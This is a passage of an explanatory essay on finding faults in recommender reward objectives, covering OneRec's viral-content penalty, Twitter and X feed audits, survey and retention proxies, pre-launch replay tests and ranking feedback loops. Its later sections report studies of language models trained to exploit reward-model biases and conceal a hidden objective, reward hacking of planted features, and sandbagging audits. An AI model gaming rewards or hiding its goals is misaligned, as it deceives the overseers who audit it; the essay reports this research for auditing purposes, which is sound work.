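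The team also changed the reward to reduce a kind of content it did not want. Many Kuaishou accounts are "viral content farms", which mostly publish clipped and reused videos of uneven quality. Without a filter after the recommender, OneRec showed users considerably more of these videos. The team therefore set a limit on their share of recommendations and, above that limit, multiplied their P-Score by a number α between 0 and 1:

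r′(u,i) = α r(u,i) if i is viral content, and r(u,i) otherwise

Suppose the average P-Score in a group is 0.30 and a viral video has 0.40. Training would make the recommender more likely to recommend the video. If α is 0.7, the video's reward falls to 0.28, slightly below average, and training makes the recommender less likely to recommend it. Viral videos with higher P-Scores still get higher rewards than those with lower ones, because their scores are all multiplied by the same α.

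The change reduced the exposure of viral content by 9.59 per cent, while watch time and time in the app remained stable, so people seem to have been about as willing to watch what replaced it. But the method requires labelling viral videos, and it doesn't explain why the P-Score favoured them. If the reason was their fast editing, for instance, the policy could still learn to favour fast editing in videos without the label.

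The next version of OneRec added a reward based on what users actually did. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that this avoids reward hacking, since there is no reward model whose errors the policy can exploit. The reward is based on how long a user watched a video. Because people tend to watch long videos for longer, the system compares that time with the same user's times for earlier videos of similar length. If 20 seconds is among a user's longest times for 25-second clips, and 40 seconds is among their shortest for five-minute videos, the clip would rank higher even though the user watched it for half as long.

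Videos in the top quarter of a batch by this measure get a value of +1, videos that the user marks as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0. The correction removes the advantage of length but not the advantage of a high item mean. If almost everyone watches a clip of a falling cat to the end, it will rank high against almost every user's other short videos, and the policy can still learn to show it to everyone.

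## When is a high-scoring pattern a fault in the objective?

If a recommender shows everyone a clip of a falling cat, it may be overlooking what people want, or people may like the clip. The scores would look the same in both cases. Weights, lifts, edits and internal features can show what raises a score, but any useful score favours some content over the rest. If users are glad to have seen the angry posts, a lift of 3 for anger means the ranking model is working. To find a fault, the analyst needs a second measurement that is closer to the target than the score is and was not used to build the score.

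### Comparing an attribute's two effects

The analyst starts with posts that have both a score and a measurement of the target, such as the user's rating of whether the post was worth their time. The methods in the previous sections then estimate each attribute's effect on the score and on the rating. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the score or rating, respectively, puts both on the same scale. An attribute that raises the score and lowers the rating is the clearest sign of a fault. A large gap between the two effects is a weaker sign if both are in the same direction.

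Suppose that users rate 2,000 posts, of which a fifth are funny and 8 per cent are angry.

| Attribute | Effect on score (SD) | Effect on rating (SD) | 95% interval for rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | +0.30 | +0.12 | +0.01 to +0.23 |
| Anger | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.36 to −0.04 |

Anger raises the score and lowers the ratings, so the system is promoting posts that users value less. Humour may also look over-rewarded, because its effect on the score is two and a half times its effect on the ratings. But no score follows its target perfectly. If a post that scores one SD higher gets a rating only 0.3 SD higher on average, humour's effect on the score should go with a gain of about 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 in the ratings, and the actual gain is 0.12. Anger should go with a gain of 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, and the ratings fall by 0.20 instead. The discrepancy is

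δ(a) = βₜ(a) − kβₛ(a)

where βₜ(a) and βₛ(a) are the attribute's effects on the target and the score, and k is the slope that links the two among posts that are alike in the attribute. Here δ is +0.03 for humour and −0.32 for anger. A negative δ means that if two posts have the same score, the one with the attribute is worth less to the user on average. A regression of the ratings on the score and the attribute together gives δ directly.

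Careless answers also distort the discrepancy less than they distort the raw gap. If half the variance in the ratings is noise, every measured effect on the rating is about 71 per cent of its true size, which widens the gap for humour. But k shrinks by the same factor, so δ gets smaller without changing sign. The choice of posts matters more. The ratings should cover a random sample of the candidate pool, because the platform's own demotions distort comparisons among the posts people see.

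Bharadwaj and colleagues compared language-model reward models' preferences for jargon and vagueness with people's preferences. Facebook made a rougher comparison in 2020 by asking users whether posts were good or bad for the world. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites the internal analysis, which found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent, were less likely than average to be rated "good" and more likely to be rated "bad".

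### Twitter's choices and its users' answers

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed in February 2023 with what its users said they wanted. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

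| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with latest tweets (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

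About 62 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the political tweets among the latest tweets. GPT-4's labels showed the same overall pattern as the readers' labels, so the difference probably doesn't come from readers seeing anger that wasn't there.

Users slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall, but for political tweets, anger and preference moved in opposite directions, as in the invented example. The audit compared two feeds and did not isolate the effect of anger on what people wanted. In 2023 only about half of the ranked feed's candidates came from accounts the user followed, according to Li and Gao, so people may have wanted its political tweets less because strangers wrote them. Comparing angry and calm political tweets from followed accounts in the study's public data would help separate the two explanations. The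 participants were also younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey.

Milli and colleagues then tested a feed ranked by people's answers. They gave each of a user's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The new feed contained less anger, sadness and partisanship than Twitter's, and more happiness. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side remained about as common, and there were fewer tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show more tweets from the reader's own side.

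A platform could not repeat this exactly, because it would have to predict most of the answers. If answers followed a normal distribution, picking the better half of a user's tweets by the user's real answers would raise the average answer by about 0.8 SD. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate with the answers at around 0.2. Picking by those predictions would raise the average by only 0.16 SD.

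### Later evidence from X

X replaced that ranker with Phoenix in January 2026, so the audit can't show how strongly Phoenix favours anger. Several newer papers test X's feed, but their data also predate the change, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable audit of the current system yet.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, came closest to a full comparison of score and target. In September and October 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American users and had a language model label the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They looked only at posts from accounts each person followed, which removes the problem of posts from strangers, and estimated how each value affected a post's chance of entering the ranked feed. They then compared the ranking of these 19 effects with each person's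 own ranking of the values.

The average correlation between the values the feed promoted and people's own was −0.15, so the feed tended to promote the values that people cared about less. For posts from the accounts people followed, the correlation was +0.30. The feed favoured tradition, rule-following and security over caring and dependability. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

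These correlations are modest, and people's values are only a loose guide to what they want to read. Someone who values caring for others may not want to read posts about it, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they wanted each post. They explain the mismatch by proposing that people reply to posts they disagree with, and X then shows them more of those posts. Participants' likes and reposts fit their values, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.41, while the correlation for replies was −0.07 for Democrats and +0.06 for Republicans. But replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagements. If that share holds for the 961 engagements with labelled posts, the finding about replies depends on about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment.

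Experiments that change the feed can measure effects that ratings of single posts miss. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on their well-being or on how much they disliked the other party. Tweets that briefly make people feel worse about their opponents, as in the 2023 audit, may therefore not change their attitudes over several weeks. The shift in opinion is a fault if the platform wants to leave users' politics alone, but not if it cares only about their well-being.

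A browser extension can also replace the platform's ranking with another. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this on Facebook, X and Reddit from the summer of 2024, with five treatments and a control group. They report that re-ranking can reduce polarization without lowering engagement, which suggests that a feed can keep people active without its most divisive posts. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, so the results describe the people who were willing to keep it that long.

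### What can stand in for the target?

Each possible second measurement has its own faults, and an analyst who ignores them may mistake an error in that measurement for an error in the score.

Surveys about single posts are the most direct. Platforms usually show them to a random sample of users, whereas a small group of very active people produces most clicks and replies. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' review said they already used such surveys, although a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls their use in recommendation "far from pervasive". Wording has a large effect. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. On a five-point scale they mostly choose 4 or 5, so YouTube once made most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding".

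People can also be wrong about what they have read. In his earlier essay, Cunningham says that users often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time. He also says that platforms try several survey wordings and keep the one whose answers best match their existing measures of bad content. This can make the survey useless as an independent check, because it will tend to confirm the platform's view of anger or nudity, whatever users think.

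Surveys about the whole service avoid some of these problems but rarely detect an effect. Ranking changes typically move measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 in each group for 0.01 SD. Even if it detects an effect, that effect is for the whole feed, so it doesn't show which kind of post was responsible.

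*Quality ratings* are assessments of an item that don't depend on who is viewing it. They may come from paid raters, classifiers or facts about the source, such as a publisher's credibility. They are easy to attach to every post, and they often show that quality conflicts with engagement, particularly in politics and health. Facebook responded in 2021 by removing the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop had also changed their ranking for such topics.

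Comparing the quality of whole feeds can mislead, however. When researchers gave people chronological feeds in 2020, the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. But the ranking behind the ordinary feeds also included terms that demoted untrustworthy sources, so the rise doesn't show that engagement favours trustworthy ones.

Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, avoided this problem by simulating a feed that ranks by engagement alone. The study covers Reddit's largest politics community, where people post and discuss news articles. It measures engagement by comments and quality by the publisher's credibility. To simulate a new order, Moehring first had to separate the effect of an article's position from that of its appeal. Moehring used Reddit's published code to recompute the ranking scores and looked at what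 happened when one article's score just overtook another's. Moving from second place to first raised new comments by 43.6 per cent.

In the simulation, the personalised ranking gave users who usually commented on credible publishers more content from those publishers, and gave users who leaned towards less credible publishers even more from those. Ranking by the same score can therefore be good for one group and bad for another. Moehring also estimates that maximising engagement with credible publishers would reduce total comments by 5.0 per cent. A compromise raised the average user's share of engagement with credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points and reduced total comments by only 2.0 per cent, about as much as giving up personalisation would.

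Those drawbacks apply to comments in one community, and a credible publisher can still print a bad article. The measure also reflects what Moehring thinks platform managers care about because advertisers and regulators do, and it doesn't show that readers would be happier. Another kind of quality signal gives users more say by counting a post as better if people who usually disagree with each other respond well to it. A Facebook study of comments from 2020 found that content with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality. But a post can please both sides and still be wrong, or it can matter a great deal to only one side.

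*Retention*, meaning whether people keep coming back, is what platforms care about most. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a post, but it takes a long time to measure, and a two-week test would have been misleading in both of the following cases. Facebook once removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months.

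Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run such comparisons for at least 12 months, but even 12 months may be too short to detect an effect like Facebook's. Former Meta employee Ravi Iyer told Hendrix (2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*) that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years.

Retention also belongs to a user and not to a post, so analysts have to infer how much each kind of content contributes. Cunningham gives a formula for this. If e is a post's engagement and q its quality, both in SD from the average, its expected contribution to retention is

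[(A − CB)e + (B − CA)q] / (1 − C²)

where A is the correlation between engagement and retention, B is the correlation between quality and retention, and C is the correlation between engagement and quality. In Cunningham's experience, A and B are positive and C is negative. With invented values of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, the formula becomes 0.35e + 0.27q. An attribute that raises engagement by 0.4 and lowers quality by 0.4 would then still help retention slightly. If it lowered quality by 0.6, it would do harm. A negative effect on quality therefore doesn't always make a pattern a fault when the target is retention.

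Some content passes this test and still worries people. Cunningham reports that demoting hate speech, nudity and extreme partisanship often reduces retention. A platform that demotes them must have a goal other than retention, such as protecting the people the posts attack.

Language models are the newest option. In early 2024, the review's contributors thought generative AI might make quality labels cheaper, but they called this part of their discussion speculative. Since then, researchers have mostly used language models to label attributes. GPT-4 judged whether tweets were angry in the Twitter audit, and a fine-tuned model labelled values in the X study, but in both cases people supplied the target. Judging whether a user should have seen a post is much harder, since the model would need to know the user. Its errors might also match those of a ranking model built on a similar language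 model, in which case the two would agree even where both were wrong.

Asking people in more detail what they want may help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview with them 48 per cent of the time and the baseline feed, which didn't use their answers, 29 per cent of the time. When they set out their preferences through a structured manual process instead, they preferred the resulting feed only slightly more often than the baseline, by 33 to 28 per cent.

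### The case for trusting what people do

People who defend engagement can argue that these other measures are worse. Clicks, replies and viewing time come from real choices about how people use their time, while answering a survey doesn't require them to give up anything. Behavioural data also exist for nearly every user and post. In experiments that Cunningham summarises, people with engagement-ranked feeds typically spent at least 10 per cent more time on the service in the long run than people with chronological ones, and more of them used it each day. Jonathan Stray, who has spent years looking for alternatives to engagement, told Hendrix that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

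People may also give survey answers that make them look good, such as asking for accurate news from all sides rather than celebrity gossip. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found that young adults who wanted reliable news often engaged with unreliable posts. The participants chose better sources when they arranged a feed for an invented person, but people may choose more virtuous reading for someone else than they would enjoy themselves. The study had only 20 participants and left out people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it can't show how common the conflict is.

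The defenders' most serious objection is about who decides whether a pattern is a fault. Someone who argues with political opponents every evening may consider it worthwhile, even if the posts offend their values and a researcher would count each reply as a mismatch. Engineers at platforms have called it paternalistic to overrule such choices. Cunningham's account of how companies pick survey questions supports the suspicion that a company can present its own preferences as "what users want".

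In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that users' behaviour can mislead even a platform whose only aim is to please them. Their example is a guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would be right to refill it.

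Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and takes the reflective part's preferences as the real ones. The user views items one after another. Each is worth v̄ on average to the reflective part, as long as it is still interested, and costs W, the value of the time spent. After each item, the reflective part stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing, but the impulsive part carries on to the next one with probability p. The expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected net value to the user, S, are

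T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the part they can't stop. The table shows what happens to a user with v̄ = 2 and W = 1 when a platform changes its content in two ways.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
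| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the visit from five items to nine. One nearly doubles the visit's value to the user and the other removes most of it, but the platform can't distinguish the two changes by the length of the visit. As p rose, the platform would see engagement climb steadily until p passed 0.83, when a visit would have negative value and the user would suddenly stop coming.

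In this model, value can rise with engagement for a while before it falls if items that are harder to stop are also more enjoyable. For example, if v̄ = 2 + 0.8p and q = 0.8, the value of a visit rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. Engagement keeps growing until that point. A tempting attribute could therefore be good for users in small amounts but bad in large ones. Estimating a single average effect would miss this, so it is worth comparing ratings at low, medium and high levels of the attribute.

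Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective part is right, and someone who thinks an evening of crisps is a good evening can reject that. But their argument still weakens the claim that choices show what users want, because the same choices fit two opposite accounts of it. It also makes the scarcity of survey answers matter less. A platform that ranks by answers has to predict them for every user and post, which it does poorly, but testing whether scoring angry posts highly is a fault requires only the average answers for angry and other posts. In the invented example, 2,000 ratings were enough for that.

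Those ratings would come from the users themselves, which partly answers the objection about outsiders' values. But people might rate angry posts low only because they think they should. If so, demoting those posts for a random group of users should make that group less likely to return over the next year or two. If the group instead returns more often, that motive can't explain the result, and the reward model was probably scoring angry posts too high.

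## Can the analysis catch the fault before launch?

A retention test takes a year or two, and by then millions of people have read the angry posts. If a platform keeps records of the posts it considered for each user, it can check a new ranking model before launch by ranking those posts again and seeing what would have changed.

### Replaying logged feeds

The team saves the full candidate pool for a random sample of feed requests, along with all the inputs either model needs, and must do so at the time of each request. A post that had three replies when the user opened the app may have 3,000 a day later, and a model given the later count would be ranking with information that wasn't available when the request was made.

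Both models then score the same pools. The team applies the platform's usual re-ranking to each set of scores and labels the top ten posts from each. Because the pools are the same, the ratio of an attribute's two top-ten shares equals the ratio of its two lifts. Posts in both lists don't affect the difference between the two shares, so if the lists have seven posts in common, the team needs to label only three from each to find that difference.

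For a generative recommender, the team has to train a copy on the new reward instead, because direct ranking can hide exposure collapse.

If the team checks 40 attributes, some of the largest shifts may be due to chance, so the team should identify the largest shifts in one half of the sample and measure them again in the other half.

Double rewrites can then show whether the new model is responding to the attribute itself. Both models should score the same rewrites, and the team should measure the effects in standard deviations. If calming a post lowers its score by 0.10 SD in the old model and 0.25 SD in the new one, the new model responds more strongly to tone. If the drop is 0.10 SD in both, something else is raising the angry posts' scores, perhaps who wrote them. For a model that doesn't take text as input, the team can use matched pairs instead.

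### An invented launch

Suppose a new model fills 15 per cent of top-ten places with angry posts, compared with 12 per cent for the old one, a difference of 0.30 posts per list. If the team replayed one request from each of 2,000 users, and the difference had a standard deviation of 1.5 posts, the standard error would be 1.5/√2,000 = 0.034. The 95 per cent interval would run from 0.23 to 0.37 extra posts. Rewrites confirm that the new model responds more to anger.

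The team still has to find out whether users want these posts. It recruits 1,600 users and shows each of them an angry post that the new model moved into the top ten and a post that it pushed out. Both posts come from the user's own pool and appear in random order. The users rate whether each post was worth their time on a scale from 1 to 5.

Before collecting any ratings, the team writes down a stopping rule. The new model will go to a live trial only if the whole 95 per cent interval for the difference in ratings lies above −0.10. The angry posts score 0.12 lower on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The standard error is 1.4/√1,600 = 0.035, and the interval runs from −0.19 to −0.05. The model fails because part of the interval lies below −0.10.

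If a rule blocked the launch only when the harm was statistically significant, a harmful model would be more likely to pass with a small sample. With 100 users, the interval around the same −0.12 would run from −0.39 to +0.15, and the launch would go ahead. The team's rule would block a launch with so few users. Its drawback is that it also blocks some harmless models. With 1,600 users, it would block about one in five models whose promoted posts were exactly as good as the ones they replaced.

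The rule should also limit the number of attempts. A version with a true difference of −0.10 has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, but if the team tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent.

These ratings cover only the angry posts, and the new model may have improved the rest of the feed. So the team should also compare a random sample of all the posts that entered and left the top ten. If users prefer the new posts overall, correcting the model's response to anger makes more sense than abandoning the model.

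A version that passes can go to a small live trial. Suppose 2 per cent of users tap "not interested" in a typical week. With 50,000 users in each group, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 0.25 percentage points. But a small trial can't show how creators will respond, because most of their audience still has the old ranking, which gives creators little reason to change what they write.

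### When a correction moves the problem

Even if the team reduces the new model's response to anger, replays the same pools, and finds that angry posts are back at 12 per cent, the correction may have made another attribute more influential.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a reward model for language models. The researchers trained a small Llama model on the reward model's scores and added a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both problems. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, so a developer who tested only that would have missed them.

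Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the trained model will write different answers. The tester can distinguish the three outcomes by testing the trained model's own answers and tracking quality and several other features. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported this evidence.

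The result applies most directly to recommenders trained on a reward. There, the team would have to retrain the recommender on the corrected reward and check all 40 attributes in its output. If the model instead sorts existing posts, a replay shows the immediate effect of the correction, because the new top ten comes from the same pool. The team still has to recheck every attribute, and the replay becomes less reliable as the pool changes.

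### What the logged pools leave out

The old system chose the posts in the logged pools. If the platform is also changing its retrieval, the new system may retrieve posts that aren't in those pools, so the team has to run the new retrieval on at least part of the sample. The old ranking also affected the posts' reply counts. A post that the old model ranked low had few chances to attract replies, so the new model may give it a low score.

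Later adjustments, like X's frequent changes to its weights, can make a replay out of date. If the team stores each post's predictions and only the weights change, it can add the predictions up again with the new weights without rerunning the model.

The results also depend on which users the team samples and what it counts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, measured this in a simulation of Twitter. They trained models to predict likes and retweets, using data from volunteers whose browser extension had recorded 16.7 million views of tweets. They then built feeds for 6,363 real French accounts over 15 days in March 2023. One version ranked posts by the sum of the two predictions, and the other put the newest first. For a set of tweets T, they calculated

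amplification(T) = (views of T in the ranked feeds) / (views of T in the newest-first feeds) − 1

When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided users by their politics, they found that the ranking mostly favoured politicians who agreed with the user. Far-left users saw 42.2 per cent more tweets from communist members of the French parliament and 30.8 per cent fewer from the centrist governing party. Across all users, the ranking amplified tweets by far-right members by 69.6 per cent, and the right gained more than the left, so an auditor who saw only the overall figures could conclude that the ranking favoured the right. Both findings are correct, and the overall figure may matter more for an election, but the breakdown explains the ranking better.

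Counting people instead of views could reverse a result. Far-left users saw tweets from the far-left party LFI 34.4 per cent more often in the ranked feeds, but 9.7 per cent fewer of them saw any such tweet.

Audits that use fake accounts can also understate the difference between the two feeds, because these accounts often follow few people. In the simulation, for accounts that followed between 10 and 100 others, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the newest-first feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. With a realistic mix of accounts, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An audit using only the smaller accounts would have found a gap of two hours instead of nearly four.

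The simulation didn't use Twitter's ranker, and it gave amplification figures from 12 to 108 per cent, while Twitter's own researchers had found amplification consistently above 100 per cent. The simulation also treated each day's feed as independent of the last, so a post's success on Monday couldn't affect the ranking on Tuesday.

### How a ranking feeds on its own results

*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models the feedback that this simulation leaves out. Users arrive one at a time and choose from a ranked list of news items about a question with a true answer. Users' opinions and items' positions are both normally distributed around the truth. Before clicking, users can tell only which side an item is on. Most prefer their own side, and all are more likely to click on items near the top. After reading an item, a user may "highlight" it, for instance by liking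 or sharing it, but only if its position is within half a standard deviation of their opinion.

A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η. The platform re-sorts the list by popularity before the next user arrives, so η works much like a weight on likes and shares.

The central assumption is that people with more extreme opinions highlight more. In the simplest version, a user whose opinion is x standard deviations from the centre is willing to highlight items with probability

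p(x) = 1 − exp(−x²/2)

which is 0 at the centre, 39 per cent at one standard deviation and 86 per cent at two. In the long run, the clicks on an item at position y are approximately proportional to

1 + η μ(y)

where μ(y) is the share of all users who would be willing to highlight it. From the formula for p, μ is about 1.5 per cent for an item at the truth and 8.2 per cent for an item 1.5 standard deviations away, although far fewer people hold opinions close to the second item. If η is 0, the two items get equal numbers of clicks. If η is 10, the extreme item gets 1.6 times as many, and if η is 100, it gets 3.7 times as many.

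In the paper's simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. A replay would show only the start of this process, because it uses popularity counts from the old ranking. The team could simulate users' clicks, update the counts and rank again for many rounds, but if the ranking model also predicts the clicks, its errors will accumulate.

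The model uses a fixed set of items, so nobody writes new ones in response to the ranking. Users' opinions don't change either, and in the basic version everyone gets a list sorted by past popularity instead of personal predictions. The assumption about extreme users may also hold only for some topics. Germano and colleagues cite data on over 10 million Facebook users in which shares of political and world news clustered at the ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. A larger weight on shares might distort the ranking of political news without affecting football.

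Surveys from Italy and the United States cover the period around Facebook's 2018 change, which raised the weights on shares and reactions. Afterwards, people who got political news from the internet, and Facebook in particular, became more likely than others to report extreme views and hostility to the other side. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights, because the same update also increased personalisation. The effect on extreme views may have taken time to appear, in which case a short live trial would have missed it.

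### Users and creators who respond

Users can also try to change their own feeds. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to measure whether they can. An auditor has to specify what to change, which outcome to observe and how to turn the outcome into a number. Here the auditor changes how a user responds and observes what the recommender offers next, rather than changing the recommender and observing the list, as in a replay.

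One of their measures is *reachability*, the highest chance of getting a particular item that a user could achieve by responding differently. For a single step it is

max over f of E[ P(Aₜ₊₁ = j | do(Oₜ = f(Aₜ))) ]

Here Aₜ is what the user gets at time t, Oₜ is the user's ratings, j is the item in question, and f is any rule for choosing ratings. "Do" means that the auditor sets the ratings instead of observing the user's choices. Earlier research defined this one-step measure, and Sharma and colleagues extend it to several steps, during which the recommender keeps learning. They also measure *stability*, which is how little one person's recommendations change when other people alter their ratings. In their tests, a matrix-factorisation recommender gave users more control over their own recommendations than a recurrent neural network did, but it also let other users influence those recommendations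 more.

The launch team could use the same idea to test how easily someone can get away from angry posts, by simulating users who stop replying to them. If the posts' share of the feed fell from 15 to 8 per cent after five sessions with the old model, but only to 13 per cent with the new one, angry posts would be harder to escape under the new model. Reachability itself assumes that users follow the best possible strategy, which a real user may never discover.

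Creators adapt too. Sharma and colleagues mention sellers who post near-copies of a listing to get more chances to be recommended. To anticipate this, the team could pay a few creators, or prompt a language model, to write posts that score as high as possible. The team would then add these posts to logged pools and ask users to rate those that reach the top. This would show whether a loophole exists, but not how soon creators would find it.

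A short test run could miss a fault in the reward because the model may not have started exploiting it yet. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on scores from a language-model judge and added a bonus for a planted feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two it never did, even though the bonus was always available.

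The model tended to find a feature sooner if the feature was already more common in good answers. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful early answer had the feature, divided by the same odds for unsuccessful answers. In one dataset, the ratio was 1.09 for the planted words, which the model began exploiting at step 116, and 0.53 for self-praise, which it began exploiting at step 478. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and creators don't learn the way a training procedure does. But a recommender team could calculate the same ratio from logged posts and user ratings, and plan longer training runs if the ratio is low.

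### Would the search find a fault nobody knew of?

A team that finds a shift towards anger doesn't know what it has missed. To estimate how often a search fails, someone has to plant a fault and have people look for it without telling them what it is. Researchers have done this with language models.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four auditing teams discovered the hidden objective. The team that failed had no access to the training data, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). For a recommender, the equivalent data would be the records of who clicked on and replied to what, which outsiders rarely have.

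AI agents can repeat such a search many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining many agents' findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used the same test while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

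Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether agents could identify 14 behaviours planted across 56 language models, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The agents had ten guesses per model. They succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool, in which another model wrote varied texts for the target to continue. The average success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to hide it, ranging from 22.2 per cent for the hardest combination to 51.3 per cent for the easiest.

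The agents sometimes had the evidence but missed what it meant. One model had learned to pass tests by writing programs that contained the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A team reading a long list of lifts could make the same mistake.

A planted fault may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some ways of planting a behaviour damage a model's other abilities. Across 19 models, scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.76 with how much the planted behaviour showed up when the researchers translated a model's internal states into words. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect damage from the planting.

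The highest detection figures come from a method that would be difficult to use on a ranking model. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on to review the answers of a public replication of the Marks model. The add-on flagged 96.6 per cent of the answers that exploited a planted bias and wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of the others. It often explained the bias in words, for instance that reward models give higher scores to answers that put a country's population in brackets. A ranking model outputs only numbers, so it can't produce such explanations.

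Searches have also found faults that nobody planted. Fein and colleagues found a previously unreported bias in language-model reward models, related to the order of answers. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search of preference data that, without being told to look for them, rediscovered known biases involving length, formatting and refusals. That search didn't check whether any particular reward model had learned these biases. Neither result shows what share of faults a search would find.

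Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for a recommender. Researchers could train 40 copies of a ranking model. In the training data for 20 of them, they would add replies to posts that have one secretly chosen attribute, and the other 20 would train on unaltered data. If auditors identified the attribute in 14 of the 20 altered copies, the detection rate would be 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 46 to 88 per cent. The unaltered copies would show how often the auditors raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of language models that deliberately underperform, had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate well.

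### Who can run the check?

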